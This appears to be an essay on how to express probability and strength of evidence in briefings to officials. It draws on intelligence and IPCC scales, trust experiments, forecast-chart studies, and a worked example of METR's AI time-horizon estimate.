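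American intelligence analysts found that they could not reliably convey odds in words. In March 1951, an official estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". As Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had been thinking of a 65% chance of an attack, but the planners had assumed something much lower. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

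Kent and a colleague drew up a table of five phrases: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They kept "possible", on its own, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues thought the precision was bogus, and Kent gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

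Kent used "possible" when the evidence was too poor to give odds, but readers could not tell from "probable" how good the evidence was. In his example, a briefing officer with almost no evidence says that a foreign power will "probably" extend a new airfield's runways sooner or later, because doing so would make sense for that country. An analyst with intercepted construction plans might use the same word.

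### Separate scales for likelihood and evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which both brief governments, now each use one scale for likelihood and another for the evidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's rules, and Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), sets out the American ones.

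| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

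A minister who receives briefings from both American intelligence analysts and the IPCC could easily misread one because their scales differ. The analysts call an 85% chance "very likely", while the IPCC calls it "likely". The analysts call a 40% chance "unlikely", while the IPCC calls it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's bands also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

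IPCC authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which is not a probability. They usually publish either a likelihood or a confidence level. A likelihood without a confidence level implies that confidence is high or very high, and authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know. Under these rules, supplier B's guess would get no percentage, only a phrase such as "limited evidence, low agreement". Supplier A's "60%" could appear without a confidence level, but only a reader who knows the rule would realise that this implies high or very high confidence.

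The ratings depend on judgement. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently in the 2013–14 report and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a proposal for policy research, finds that confidence statements often rest on expert opinion rather than a process others could repeat.

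American intelligence analysts may give both a likelihood and a confidence level, but not in the same sentence. The rule followed complaints from senior readers that the combination was confusing. Confusion remained, according to a research paper with information up to April 2019 that ODNI released in 2024. Agencies defined confidence differently, and most products seemed to default to "moderate".

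The paper also shows why the two scales are not fully independent. An analyst can sensibly write, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment." But it makes no sense to write "Sylvania almost certainly will invade" with low confidence, because only strong evidence could justify near-certainty about such a rare event. When the evidence is poor, the probability should be closer to how often such events usually happen. An analyst who knows little about Sylvania can therefore still reasonably write "Sylvania almost certainly will not invade tomorrow", since countries rarely invade their neighbours on any given day. Similarly, an analyst who gives an unprecedented AI event a 95% chance but calls the evidence weak has probably got either the probability or the evidence rating wrong.

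Medicine's GRADE system makes its ratings easier to check. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs of unpublished studies, or indirectness (the patients, treatment or outcome studied differ from those in question). They can raise it, for instance when an effect is very large. "High" means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate, even if the estimate is small, so evidence that a drug prevents only two strokes per thousand patients can be rated high.

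The same method would suit many AI results. Suppose a randomised trial finds that novices with an AI model complete more steps of a laboratory task than novices without one. The evidence starts with a rating of "high". Reviewers might lower the rating one level because only 40 people took part, and another because the developer has since released a much stronger model. Giving both reasons with the "low" rating lets an official see that a larger trial of the current model would help, which she could not tell from the rating alone.

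AI researchers rarely report how likely something is or how good the evidence for it is. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that 75% of the evaluations gave no estimate of how much their results varied. They recommend giving a probability, as a range if necessary, and rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. The rating describes the knowledge available to the assessors, so a careful and honest assessment of scarce data still gets a weak rating. A laboratory that publishes a "weak" rating may therefore have done better work than one that publishes no rating.

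### How readers understood the IPCC's words

A published scale helps only if readers use it. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises an experiment that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. Almost 11,000 people in 24 countries read eight sentences from IPCC reports, in 17 languages, and estimated the probability each sentence conveyed. One randomly chosen group could consult the IPCC's table of terms, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

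| Term | Estimates within the IPCC's band, with separate table | With numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Someone picking numbers from 0 to 100 at random would land in the "likely" band 34% of the time, so the group with the separate table did little better than chance on that term. Printing the numbers roughly doubled the success rate for "very likely" and "very unlikely" and made answers more similar across languages.

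Careless answers may explain part of the pull towards 50%. A reader who understands "very likely" as about 95% can err much further below that figure than above it, so careless answers move the average towards the middle. Some people may also have given their own opinion of the climate instead of what they thought the sentence meant. Neither explanation weakens the case for printing the numbers, because people were randomly assigned to the two groups. But even people who saw the numbers gave estimates outside the stated range more than half the time.

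Budescu also wants the IPCC to move its bands closer to ordinary usage. He and other colleagues derived new bands from what Americans said the four terms meant, then checked those bands against the Australian and British answers. About 40% of those answers fitted the new bands, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. IPCC authors could still narrow a band when the evidence allowed it, as in "likely (65–75%)".

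Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that IPCC authors disagreed about the findings. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider them carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, because none of the policymakers from 195 countries who attended a launch had raised a serious objection. Their silence is weak evidence that they understood the terms, since Kent's colleagues had not objected to "serious possibility" either. The experiment tested members of the public, who may understand the terms less well than climate officials do, and it did not test the confidence scale.

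### Belief and plausibility

For AI catastrophes there is so little evidence that some analysts would rather not begin with a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes dividing an assessment into three parts that add up to 1: the evidence for a claim (C), the evidence against it (N), and ignorance (I). Then

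belief = C  plausibility = 1 − N = C + I  probability = C/(C + N)

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could have stars too. The probability is 1/3 if stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones.

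If 0.3 of the evidence supports a claim, 0.2 opposes it and 0.5 is uncommitted, belief is 0.3 and plausibility is 0.8 (0.3 + 0.5). The probability is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. A forecast based on a long record might also be 60%, but with 0.57 of the evidence for, 0.38 against and 0.05 uncommitted, so belief is 0.57 and plausibility is 0.62. The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much evidence is missing.

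The method can also show what people disagree about. Lohn cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, while sceptics put it at 0.1%. In principle, both groups could assign the same belief, 0.0005, to extinction. The sceptics would have 0.4995 against and 0.5 uncommitted, and the worried group 0.0015 against and 0.998 uncommitted. They would then agree about the case for extinction but disagree about the case against it and how much anyone knows. Nobody asked them the questions that would show whether this was true, although their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the case for extinction.

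Bayesians object that a decision still needs one probability. Suppose a safeguard costs £40 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss exceeds 40%, but that threshold falls between a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.8, so the official has to turn the pair into one number. Lohn's formula divides the uncommitted half in proportion to the known evidence and gives 60%. Dividing it equally gives 0.3 + 0.25, or 55%. Both numbers favour buying the safeguard. With 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 uncommitted, however, the two methods give 25% and almost 50%, so whether the safeguard is worth buying depends on the method. A Bayesian would rather argue openly about the starting assumption. She can also express weak evidence without new terms, by stating how far her probability would move after a few trials, as in the example of the two suppliers.

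The usual reply, developed by the statistician Philippe Smets, is that describing evidence and choosing an action are separate tasks. Analysts can report their ignorance explicitly and convert it into a probability only when someone has to act. The official then sees how much of the 60% came from the conversion, and may prefer to fund research or take a reversible step. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of the method, accepts that its vocabulary fits how people summarise their observations.

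Combining estimates from several experts is harder. Suppose one expert assigns 0.15 to a catastrophe and 0.85 to no catastrophe, another assigns 0.2 and 0.8, and neither assigns anything to ignorance. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.03 for agreement on a catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe, and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 0.04. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32. Both rules assume that the experts are independent, which is rarely true of AI forecasters who read the same papers. Lohn describes another method for experts who share their evidence, and concedes that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming.

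Officials can adopt the most useful part of the proposal without doing the arithmetic. Lohn recommends that they keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Answers in words are probably safer than a printed plausibility. In the example with 0.996 uncommitted, the plausibility of extinction is 0.997, which a hurried reader could mistake for a forecast.

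### What AI safety documents leave unclear

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names two general problems with the evidence. The "evaluation gap" is that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The "evidence dilemma" is that governments may act too early on poor evidence or too late if they wait for more. Both terms describe the field as a whole, but an official also needs to know how much these problems affect a particular finding.

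For example, the report says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. An official reading this cannot tell how likely such help is or how good the evidence is. Novices may have done measurably better with the model's help. Or the model may have answered every test question correctly, leaving the testers with nothing harder to ask, or the questions may have had little to do with laboratory work. If the tests showed real help, the official should concentrate on safeguards. In the other cases the doubt is about the test, and she should also pay for a better one.

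AI laboratories usually report their own tests in a *system card*, a document published with a new model. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the wording of several. In the card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium" risk and wrote that it "marginally" crossed the threshold from low. It reported that only text had crossed the threshold and that voice stayed at low. "Medium" has a definition, because OpenAI had registered the thresholds in advance. "Marginally" describes how far the result was past the threshold but not how precisely the test measured it, so readers cannot tell from the word whether the margin of error was small or large.

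Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, is clearer about conditions. It defines *prompt injection* as a malicious instruction hidden in material an AI system processes for its user. It reports how often such attacks succeeded with and without safeguards in coding, operating a computer and browsing the web. Readers can see how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the safeguards. They may still not know whether a low success rate means the system is robust or the attacks were weak. Samadi cites a Google DeepMind report which found that testing with attacks not adapted to the defence can create false confidence. A summary should therefore describe the attackers as well as the score, for example "10 of 1,000 attacks succeeded; the attackers knew the defence and had a week to revise their methods".

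On biological and other mass-casualty weapons, the same card reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decided "ASL-3" safeguards, the third level in the company's own scheme, were appropriate. A company may choose a safeguard level because tests showed a danger or because they failed to rule one out. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, only that it could no longer clearly rule this out. A similar sentence beside every safeguard level would show officials which reason applied.

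People also repeat labels more often than the sentences that qualify them, and Samadi suspects that readers will remember "medium" and forget "marginally". Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide its future supply of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. In case the tables became separated from the written warnings, the analysts printed a red note across them saying that the figures rested on assumptions and that nobody should use them without the full caution. A chart of AI test results could include a similar note inside the image, so that anyone who copies the chart also copies the warning.

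## What readers take from ranges, words and charts

Even a warning that stays with the numbers could do harm if it makes readers distrust the people who wrote it or gives them an excuse not to act. The review *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* (2020) describes a dispute over this. Some researchers expect openness about uncertainty to build trust and make decisions more legitimate. Others, including the psychologist Magda Osman and two colleagues, argue that such openness may "do more harm than good".

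Critics of admitting uncertainty have some evidence. In research by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, readers generally thought an agency was honest to admit uncertainty, but that honesty did not seem to make up for their doubts about its competence. Opponents of a policy can also exploit such admissions, as they did in the debates over tobacco and climate change.

One worry about using ranges in AI policy is that they may cause delay. An official who reads "between 5 and 66 hours" may decide to wait for a better number, and a company that opposes a new rule can quote the lower figure. But a range can also give officials a reason to act. Suppose a ministry plans a safeguard for systems with time horizons above 40 hours. If its officials see only METR's best estimate of 12 hours, they may conclude that the safeguard can wait. If they also see the upper figure of 66 hours, they know that the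 system may already be past the threshold.

### A range or a vague caveat

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran the main experiments on trust, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people in the UK read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third instead added a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Readers then answered questions on seven-point scales, and the results were similar for all three topics.

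| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Psychologists often report such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. The caveat lowered trust in the number by a *d* of 0.75. If the answers are bell-shaped, this means that in about 70% of random pairings, a person who saw only the estimate would trust it more than a person who also saw the caveat. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. For the range, *d* was 0.17, or about 55% of pairings, and the difference was not statistically significant.

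The two versions contained different information, so this comparison does not prove that numbers are better than words. Readers could learn from the unemployment range that the estimate was probably within 5% of the truth. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean 5% or 30%, so a careful reader had good reason to trust the number less. A fairer test would use a caveat with the same content as the range, such as "the true figure is probably within 5% of this".

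Lower trust in a number is also not always harmful. Someone who assumed that the government counts the unemployed exactly should trust the figure less after learning that it doesn't. It is more worrying if readers lose trust in the people who admitted the uncertainty, because that punishes honesty. In this experiment, the caveat slightly reduced trust in those people (*d* = 0.28), but the range did not.

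### Readers barely noticed the width

The second experiment, with 877 people, used only the unemployment text and varied the amount of uncertainty. Some readers saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide. The caveats changed to match, from "slightly" to "a lot" higher or lower. The amount of uncertainty made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Trust was slightly higher with the smallest amount than with the original, but the largest amount did not lower it below the original level.

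Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers had nothing to compare the range with. Few people know whether an error of 71,000 is large for an unemployment figure. All three ranges were also narrow, extending about 2% to 10% either side of the estimate, so the experiment does not show that readers would ignore the difference between 9–16 hours and 5–66 hours. The result is consistent with evidence that people give too little weight to the width of an interval, which was also the reason for trying sample sizes in place of intervals. A writer can supply a comparison, as in "this range is unusually wide, because the model solved most of the hardest tasks".

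In the third experiment, 1,200 participants read a mock news article reporting that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. One version added "range between 17,000 and 215,000". The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, as in METR's range of 5 to 66 hours. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number hardly changed. When the article gave the range without the 116,000, trust fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale. This supports giving a best estimate along with the range.

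Writing the same range as "116,000 (±99,000)" also lowered trust by about half a point. Only about 150 readers saw each version, so the difference between the two formats could be due to chance, and the ± form did not significantly lower trust in the next experiment. "An estimated 116,000" had no effect on trust, but it also did not make readers think the number was less certain. A summary that says only "METR estimates 12 hours" may therefore convey no uncertainty.

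In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested a more divisive subject, migration from the European Union, on 1,050 people representative of the UK by age, gender and region. The explicit caveat again lowered trust in the number, and no version lowered trust in the civil servants responsible for it. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, they found that ranges slightly reduced trust in the number (*d* = 0.15, compared with 0.55 for the caveat), which each experiment alone had been too small to detect. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

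### Tests outside the laboratory

The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website on October 15, 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment, which gave the rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people in the final sample, those who saw the range thought the rate slightly less certain, but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

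The participants had chosen to click on a survey link. About three-quarters were men, about three-quarters had a degree, and most already trusted the statisticians. The BBC also did not test the explicit caveat that had caused the damage in the earlier experiments. The story said that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, an increase smaller than the margin of error, so it may not have risen at all. The survey measured readers' trust but did not ask whether they had realised this.

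Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number, but not in the people who produced it. A vague caveat lowered trust in both. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, found that ranges had a similarly small effect on trust in projections of future deaths. This second result is useful for AI forecasts because most of the other experiments used present or past facts. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that their caveat, too, did not indicate how large the uncertainty was.

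### What the averages show and hide

In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles. They distinguished uncertainty about what is known (epistemic), disagreement among scientists (consensus), and technical uncertainty, a term researchers in this field generally use for error ranges and probabilities.

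| Type of uncertainty | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | *d* = +0.09 | Not significant |
| Consensus | No effect | *d* = −0.12 |
| Technical | No effect | *d* = −0.15 |

All of these effects are small. With a *d* of 0.15, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 54% of the time. The negative effects on attitudes are some evidence that openness about uncertainty weakens support for a policy, as some people fear. But support ought to weaken a little when people learn that the evidence is less certain than they had thought, and a change in attitude may not change a decision.

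*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared messages with and without uncertainty. The combined analysis showed no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies had individually found none. The result was the same for the seven studies without major flaws in method. One common flaw was a comparison message that already contained some uncertainty. For example, the "estimate only" text in the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues included the word "estimated", though their later results suggest that readers pay little attention to that word. Most of the studies used invented communicators, so they are weaker evidence about institutions that readers already trust or distrust.

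Readers can react in opposite ways even when the average effect is zero. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues asked Americans about their beliefs and then showed them evidence that fitted or contradicted those beliefs. One study (601 people) was about whether COVID-19 vaccines were linked to a facial paralysis, and the other (1,001 people) was about whether hurricanes had become more frequent. Some participants read only the finding, and others also read that it was uncertain and why.

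In the hurricane study, the effect of adding the uncertainty was roughly

change in trust in the information = 0.02 − 0.40 × C

where C is how well the evidence fitted the person's belief. Both quantities are in standard deviations, and C is 0 for an average fit. For someone one standard deviation above average, trust fell by 0.38. For someone one standard deviation below, it rose by 0.42. Across all participants the two reactions nearly cancelled out, leaving 0.02.

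Stating the uncertainty made trust depend less on whether people liked the result. For each standard deviation of better fit, trust rose by 0.50 standard deviations when the uncertainty was left out, but by only about 0.10 when it was stated. People's later beliefs also tended to move in the direction of the stated uncertainty, even among some who trusted the message less because of it. The researchers found no sign that stating the uncertainty drove people with opposing views further apart.

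If the same pattern holds for AI, a minister who thinks AI is overhyped may trust a 12-hour estimate more when its uncertainty is stated, while one who is alarmed may trust it less. But the migration experiment did not find that the effect depended on prior attitudes. Dries and colleagues suggest that its message may not have been controversial enough. Readers may also differ in how much uncertainty they will accept from scientists, as Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) propose in *Too sure or not sure enough*, an American experiment with articles about brain imaging.

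Readers' trust may also depend on the source of the doubt. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues cites a study in which experts seemed less credible when half of them said that aluminium was linked to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain. The review's other evidence is mixed. One study found more trust when scientists disclosed the uncertainty in their own work than when other experts raised it, and another found the reverse. When AI forecasters disagree, a summary should still report the disagreement, but it can add what they agree on, for example "both forecasters accept METR's data but disagree about how reliable an automated coder must be".

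### Six ways to draw a forecast

Trust is of little use if readers misunderstand the uncertainty. *Anchors aweigh*, a July 2026 Bank of England working paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, tested six ways of showing an inflation forecast. A 2024 review by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, had advised the Bank to drop its *fan charts*, which show a central line with shaded bands around it that usually widen into the future. Bernanke thought the Bank could convey the same information more directly.

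The other formats were a line alone, a line with 99% limits, a box-and-whisker plot, a dot plot of nine forecasters' central estimates, and a "speedometer" (a dial with a probability printed on each coloured segment). The researchers tested them on 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each person saw five charts. The table gives the estimated share of the public who answered two questions correctly.

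| Format | Most likely inflation rate | Probability that inflation falls in a given range |
|---|---|---|
| Line alone | 80% | Not shown on the chart |
| Fan chart | 79% | 50% |
| Line with 99% limits | 81% | 17% |
| Dot plot | 78% | Not shown on the chart |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 86% | 42% |

Readers did best on the probability question with fan charts, and adding the bands did not make the central forecast significantly harder to find. Speedometers scored slightly higher when the central forecast and the uncertainty were weighted equally, but both the public and the experts disliked them. On a seven-point scale for ease of understanding, the public gave speedometers 3.3, fan charts 4.1 and the line alone 4.9. Experts gave them 3.4, 5.8 and 6.2. McMahon and colleagues prefer fan charts because the charts did well on both accuracy and ease.

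Half the public could not read a probability from a fan chart, even though the text beside it explained that the dark band had a 70% chance of containing the outcome and the whole fan had a 90% chance. About 80% of experts could read one. A minister without training in statistics may be closer to the public than to these experts, so a chart in a briefing needs a sentence that states the probability directly.

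The line alone shows nothing about uncertainty. Half the public correctly answered that they couldn't tell how much there was, but the other half thought there was little. Many people made the same mistake with the dot plot. Its dots leave out each forecaster's own doubt, so a tight cluster can look like certainty. This is a reason to be cautious about using dots in AI forecasts. Showing every model did bring policymakers' views closer to the forecasts in the Paris climate experiment, but those charts also showed a 90% range.

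### After the forecast misses

Hiding uncertainty may help communicators at first but harm them later. An experiment with only one message cannot detect this, so McMahon and colleagues ran a second experiment in four stages, with a sample representative of the UK public. They report 1,600 participants, but each person completed two runs and the main analyses contain 1,598 observations, so there may have been closer to 800 people.

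Participants first saw 12 years of invented inflation data and made their own forecasts. They then saw a central bank's forecast, as either a line or a fan chart, and could revise theirs. Next they learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast by a randomly chosen amount. Finally they saw an updated forecast from the bank. At every stage they also gave a range for each year, and the researchers paid them for accuracy.

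| Stage | Forecasts within half a percentage point of the best possible one, two years ahead |
|---|---|
| Before the bank's forecast | 65% |
| After the bank's forecast | 90% |
| After the miss | 65% |
| After the updated forecast | 84% |

The bank's forecast was the best possible one by design, so people who moved away from it after a miss were making a mistake. Before the miss, those who saw the line were 0.03 percentage points closer to the forecast than those who saw the fan chart. After a large miss that pushed inflation up and away from the bank's longer-term forecast, those who had seen the fan chart were 0.25 points closer. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, which has a small cost up front and a larger benefit when things go wrong.

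This protection was limited. The two formats did not differ significantly when results were averaged over all kinds of miss, including those that moved inflation towards the longer-term forecast, or after the bank had updated its forecast. AI forecasters also can't assume that their central estimate is the best one. If a forecast misses because progress has sped up, readers should move away from it.

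Fan charts also made people's own ranges a little more realistic. The researchers asked for limits that would "almost certainly include the true value", yet the average range among people who saw the line was only about 1 percentage point wide, less than the 1.25 points needed to cover just the middle half of past inflation rates. Wide fans, which showed 90% of outcomes, increased people's ranges by about 0.1 points, while narrower fans had little effect at first. Most of the overconfidence remained, since a 95% range would be about 3.6 points wide if inflation follows a bell curve. Some of the overconfidence may have come from the payment scheme, which gave larger rewards for narrower ranges.

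Experiments on COVID-19 vaccines also suggest that stating uncertainty from the start protects trust when the evidence changes. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, people read a government announcement that gave a vaccine's effectiveness as either a single figure or a range with an explanation. They later learned that the vaccine worked less well than the announcement had suggested. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) reports that trust in the government's representative generally fell, but by less among people who had read the version with the range. The trial did not separate the effect of the range from that of the explanation. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 participants read a health authority's finding that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. They similarly found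 that communicating uncertainty protected trust when that finding was overturned.

METR's correction from 14.5 to 12 hours was similar. Readers who had seen only "14.5 hours" might have thought METR unreliable when the number changed, while those who had also seen the interval of 6 to 98 hours would have known the new figure was well within it. The parallel isn't exact, because METR's interval did not account for calculation errors.

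### Evidence from civil servants

Most of these participants were members of the public, who had no decision to make. *Seeing Uncertainty* (2025), by Lammers, Puimège and colleagues, instead tracked civil servants' eye movements as they read about a procurement decision. The researchers distinguished "shallow" uncertainty, which can be expressed in numbers, from "deep" uncertainty, which is too ambiguous for that. They expected readers to focus on the numbers, neglect the rest, and so become overconfident.

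When the text included quantified uncertainty, the civil servants concentrated more, not less, on the unquantified kind. The numbers also influenced their decisions, but not how confident they felt. This is some reassurance that a range such as 5 to 66 hours in an AI briefing need not distract officials from a sentence about guesswork in the human task times. But readers may look at a sentence for longer because they find it important or because they find it confusing, and the changed decisions were not necessarily better.

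The studies measured different outcomes, and success on one does not guarantee success on another. For example, a reader can trust a source but misread its chart, or understand the chart but still make a poor decision.

| Outcome | Tested on the public | Tested on officials or other specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Van der Bles and colleagues, Kerr and colleagues, Dries and colleagues | Not in these experiments |
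| Comprehension | McMahon and colleagues | McMahon and colleagues, with 75 experts |
| Revision of beliefs | McMahon and colleagues | Bosetti and colleagues in Paris; Vivalt and Coville at development bank workshops |
| Decisions | Not in these experiments | Lammers and colleagues; Vivalt and Coville, who asked people to divide money between programmes |

Many experiments, mostly on the public, have tested whether being open about uncertainty reduces trust. They found little evidence that it does when the uncertainty is given as a range. Far fewer have tested whether openness prevents action. None of these experiments used an AI evaluation result, so applying their findings to one means extrapolating from studies of unemployment, vaccines and inflation.

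A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read METR's time-horizon estimate as "12 hours", "12 hours (between 5 and 66)", "12 hours, though it could be higher or lower", or the range with the reason for its width. They could then ask how much the officials trusted METR, whether the true horizon might be 40 hours, and whether to pay for a safeguard immediately or commission more tests first. If the researchers set the costs and probabilities in advance, they could calculate the best choice and see which wording led the most officials to make it. A week later, they could tell all the officials that METR had revised its estimate and measure how much each group still trusted METR.

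## Separating evidence from judgement in a written summary

Testing the wording on officials should come last when writing a summary. The writer first needs to know what the evidence supports, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a reader's response is reasonable or biased. One workable order is:

1. State the exact claim and the decision that depends on it.
2. List each doubt about the data, the model structure and the spread among analyses or forecasters, with its size.
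3. Mark which of these doubts the published interval already includes.
4. Check the analysts: whether they worked independently, whether they fixed their choices before seeing the result, and how often their past ranges contained the outcome.
5. Write the summary, with measurements and judgements in separate sentences.
6. Test it on readers, varying the order and the wording.

METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 is good for practice because METR published estimates in March 2026 of the size of most of the doubts about it. Newer models have overtaken that result, and for those the section on robustness checks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues would be the place to start.

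### The claim and the decision

Suppose an official writes to her minister, "Claude Opus 4.6 can now complete 14-hour human tasks." Her sentence is close to a real headline, AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks*. She uses METR's uncorrected figure and omits the range around the estimate, the 50% success rate it is based on, and the restriction to software tasks.

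Reports of the trend can mislead as well. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said METR had found that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR measures the length of tasks, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale gives "twice as good" a meaning. AI Newspaper Today put the doubling time at 123 days. Both figures can be right if the shorter one covers only recent models, but a reader of both reports would think they disagreed about the facts.

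The official has to know what the minister is deciding in order to write a better sentence. Suppose the ministry requires extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours, and the minister must decide whether the rule covers Opus 4.6. The claim to examine is then "On software tasks like METR's, the model's 50% time horizon is below 40 hours."

If the minister instead wanted to know whether staff could give the model software jobs and rarely check the results, the 80% horizon would be more useful than the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes (interval 27 to 170 minutes) and a 50% horizon of 12.0 hours (interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours). In April, Lee reported the upper end of the second interval as 66 hours, but the difference is trivial for an interval this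 wide.

### The doubts and their sizes

The official can now list what might be wrong with the 12 hours.

| Doubt | Kind | Size | In METR's interval? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Data | About 5 to 60 hours | Yes | More long tasks |
| Some tasks are public | Data | 40% lower without them | Partly | New, unpublished tasks of the same type |
| Errors in the human task times | Data | About 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | No | Time more people on the longest tasks |
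| METR ignores human attempts that failed | Data | 28–47% higher | No | Include the failed attempts |
| Shape of the success curve | Structure, visible as spread among METR's twelve analyses | Up to 35% lower | No | Choose the curve in advance and report the others |
| The tasks differ from ordinary work | Structure | Unknown for this model | No | Trials on real work |

METR's interval only partly covers the doubt about public tasks. The bootstrap sometimes leaves those tasks out by chance, but resampling cannot reveal whether a model has seen the answers. The curve has only one row because METR's analyses disagree as a result of using different curves, so a separate row for ensemble spread would count the same doubt twice.

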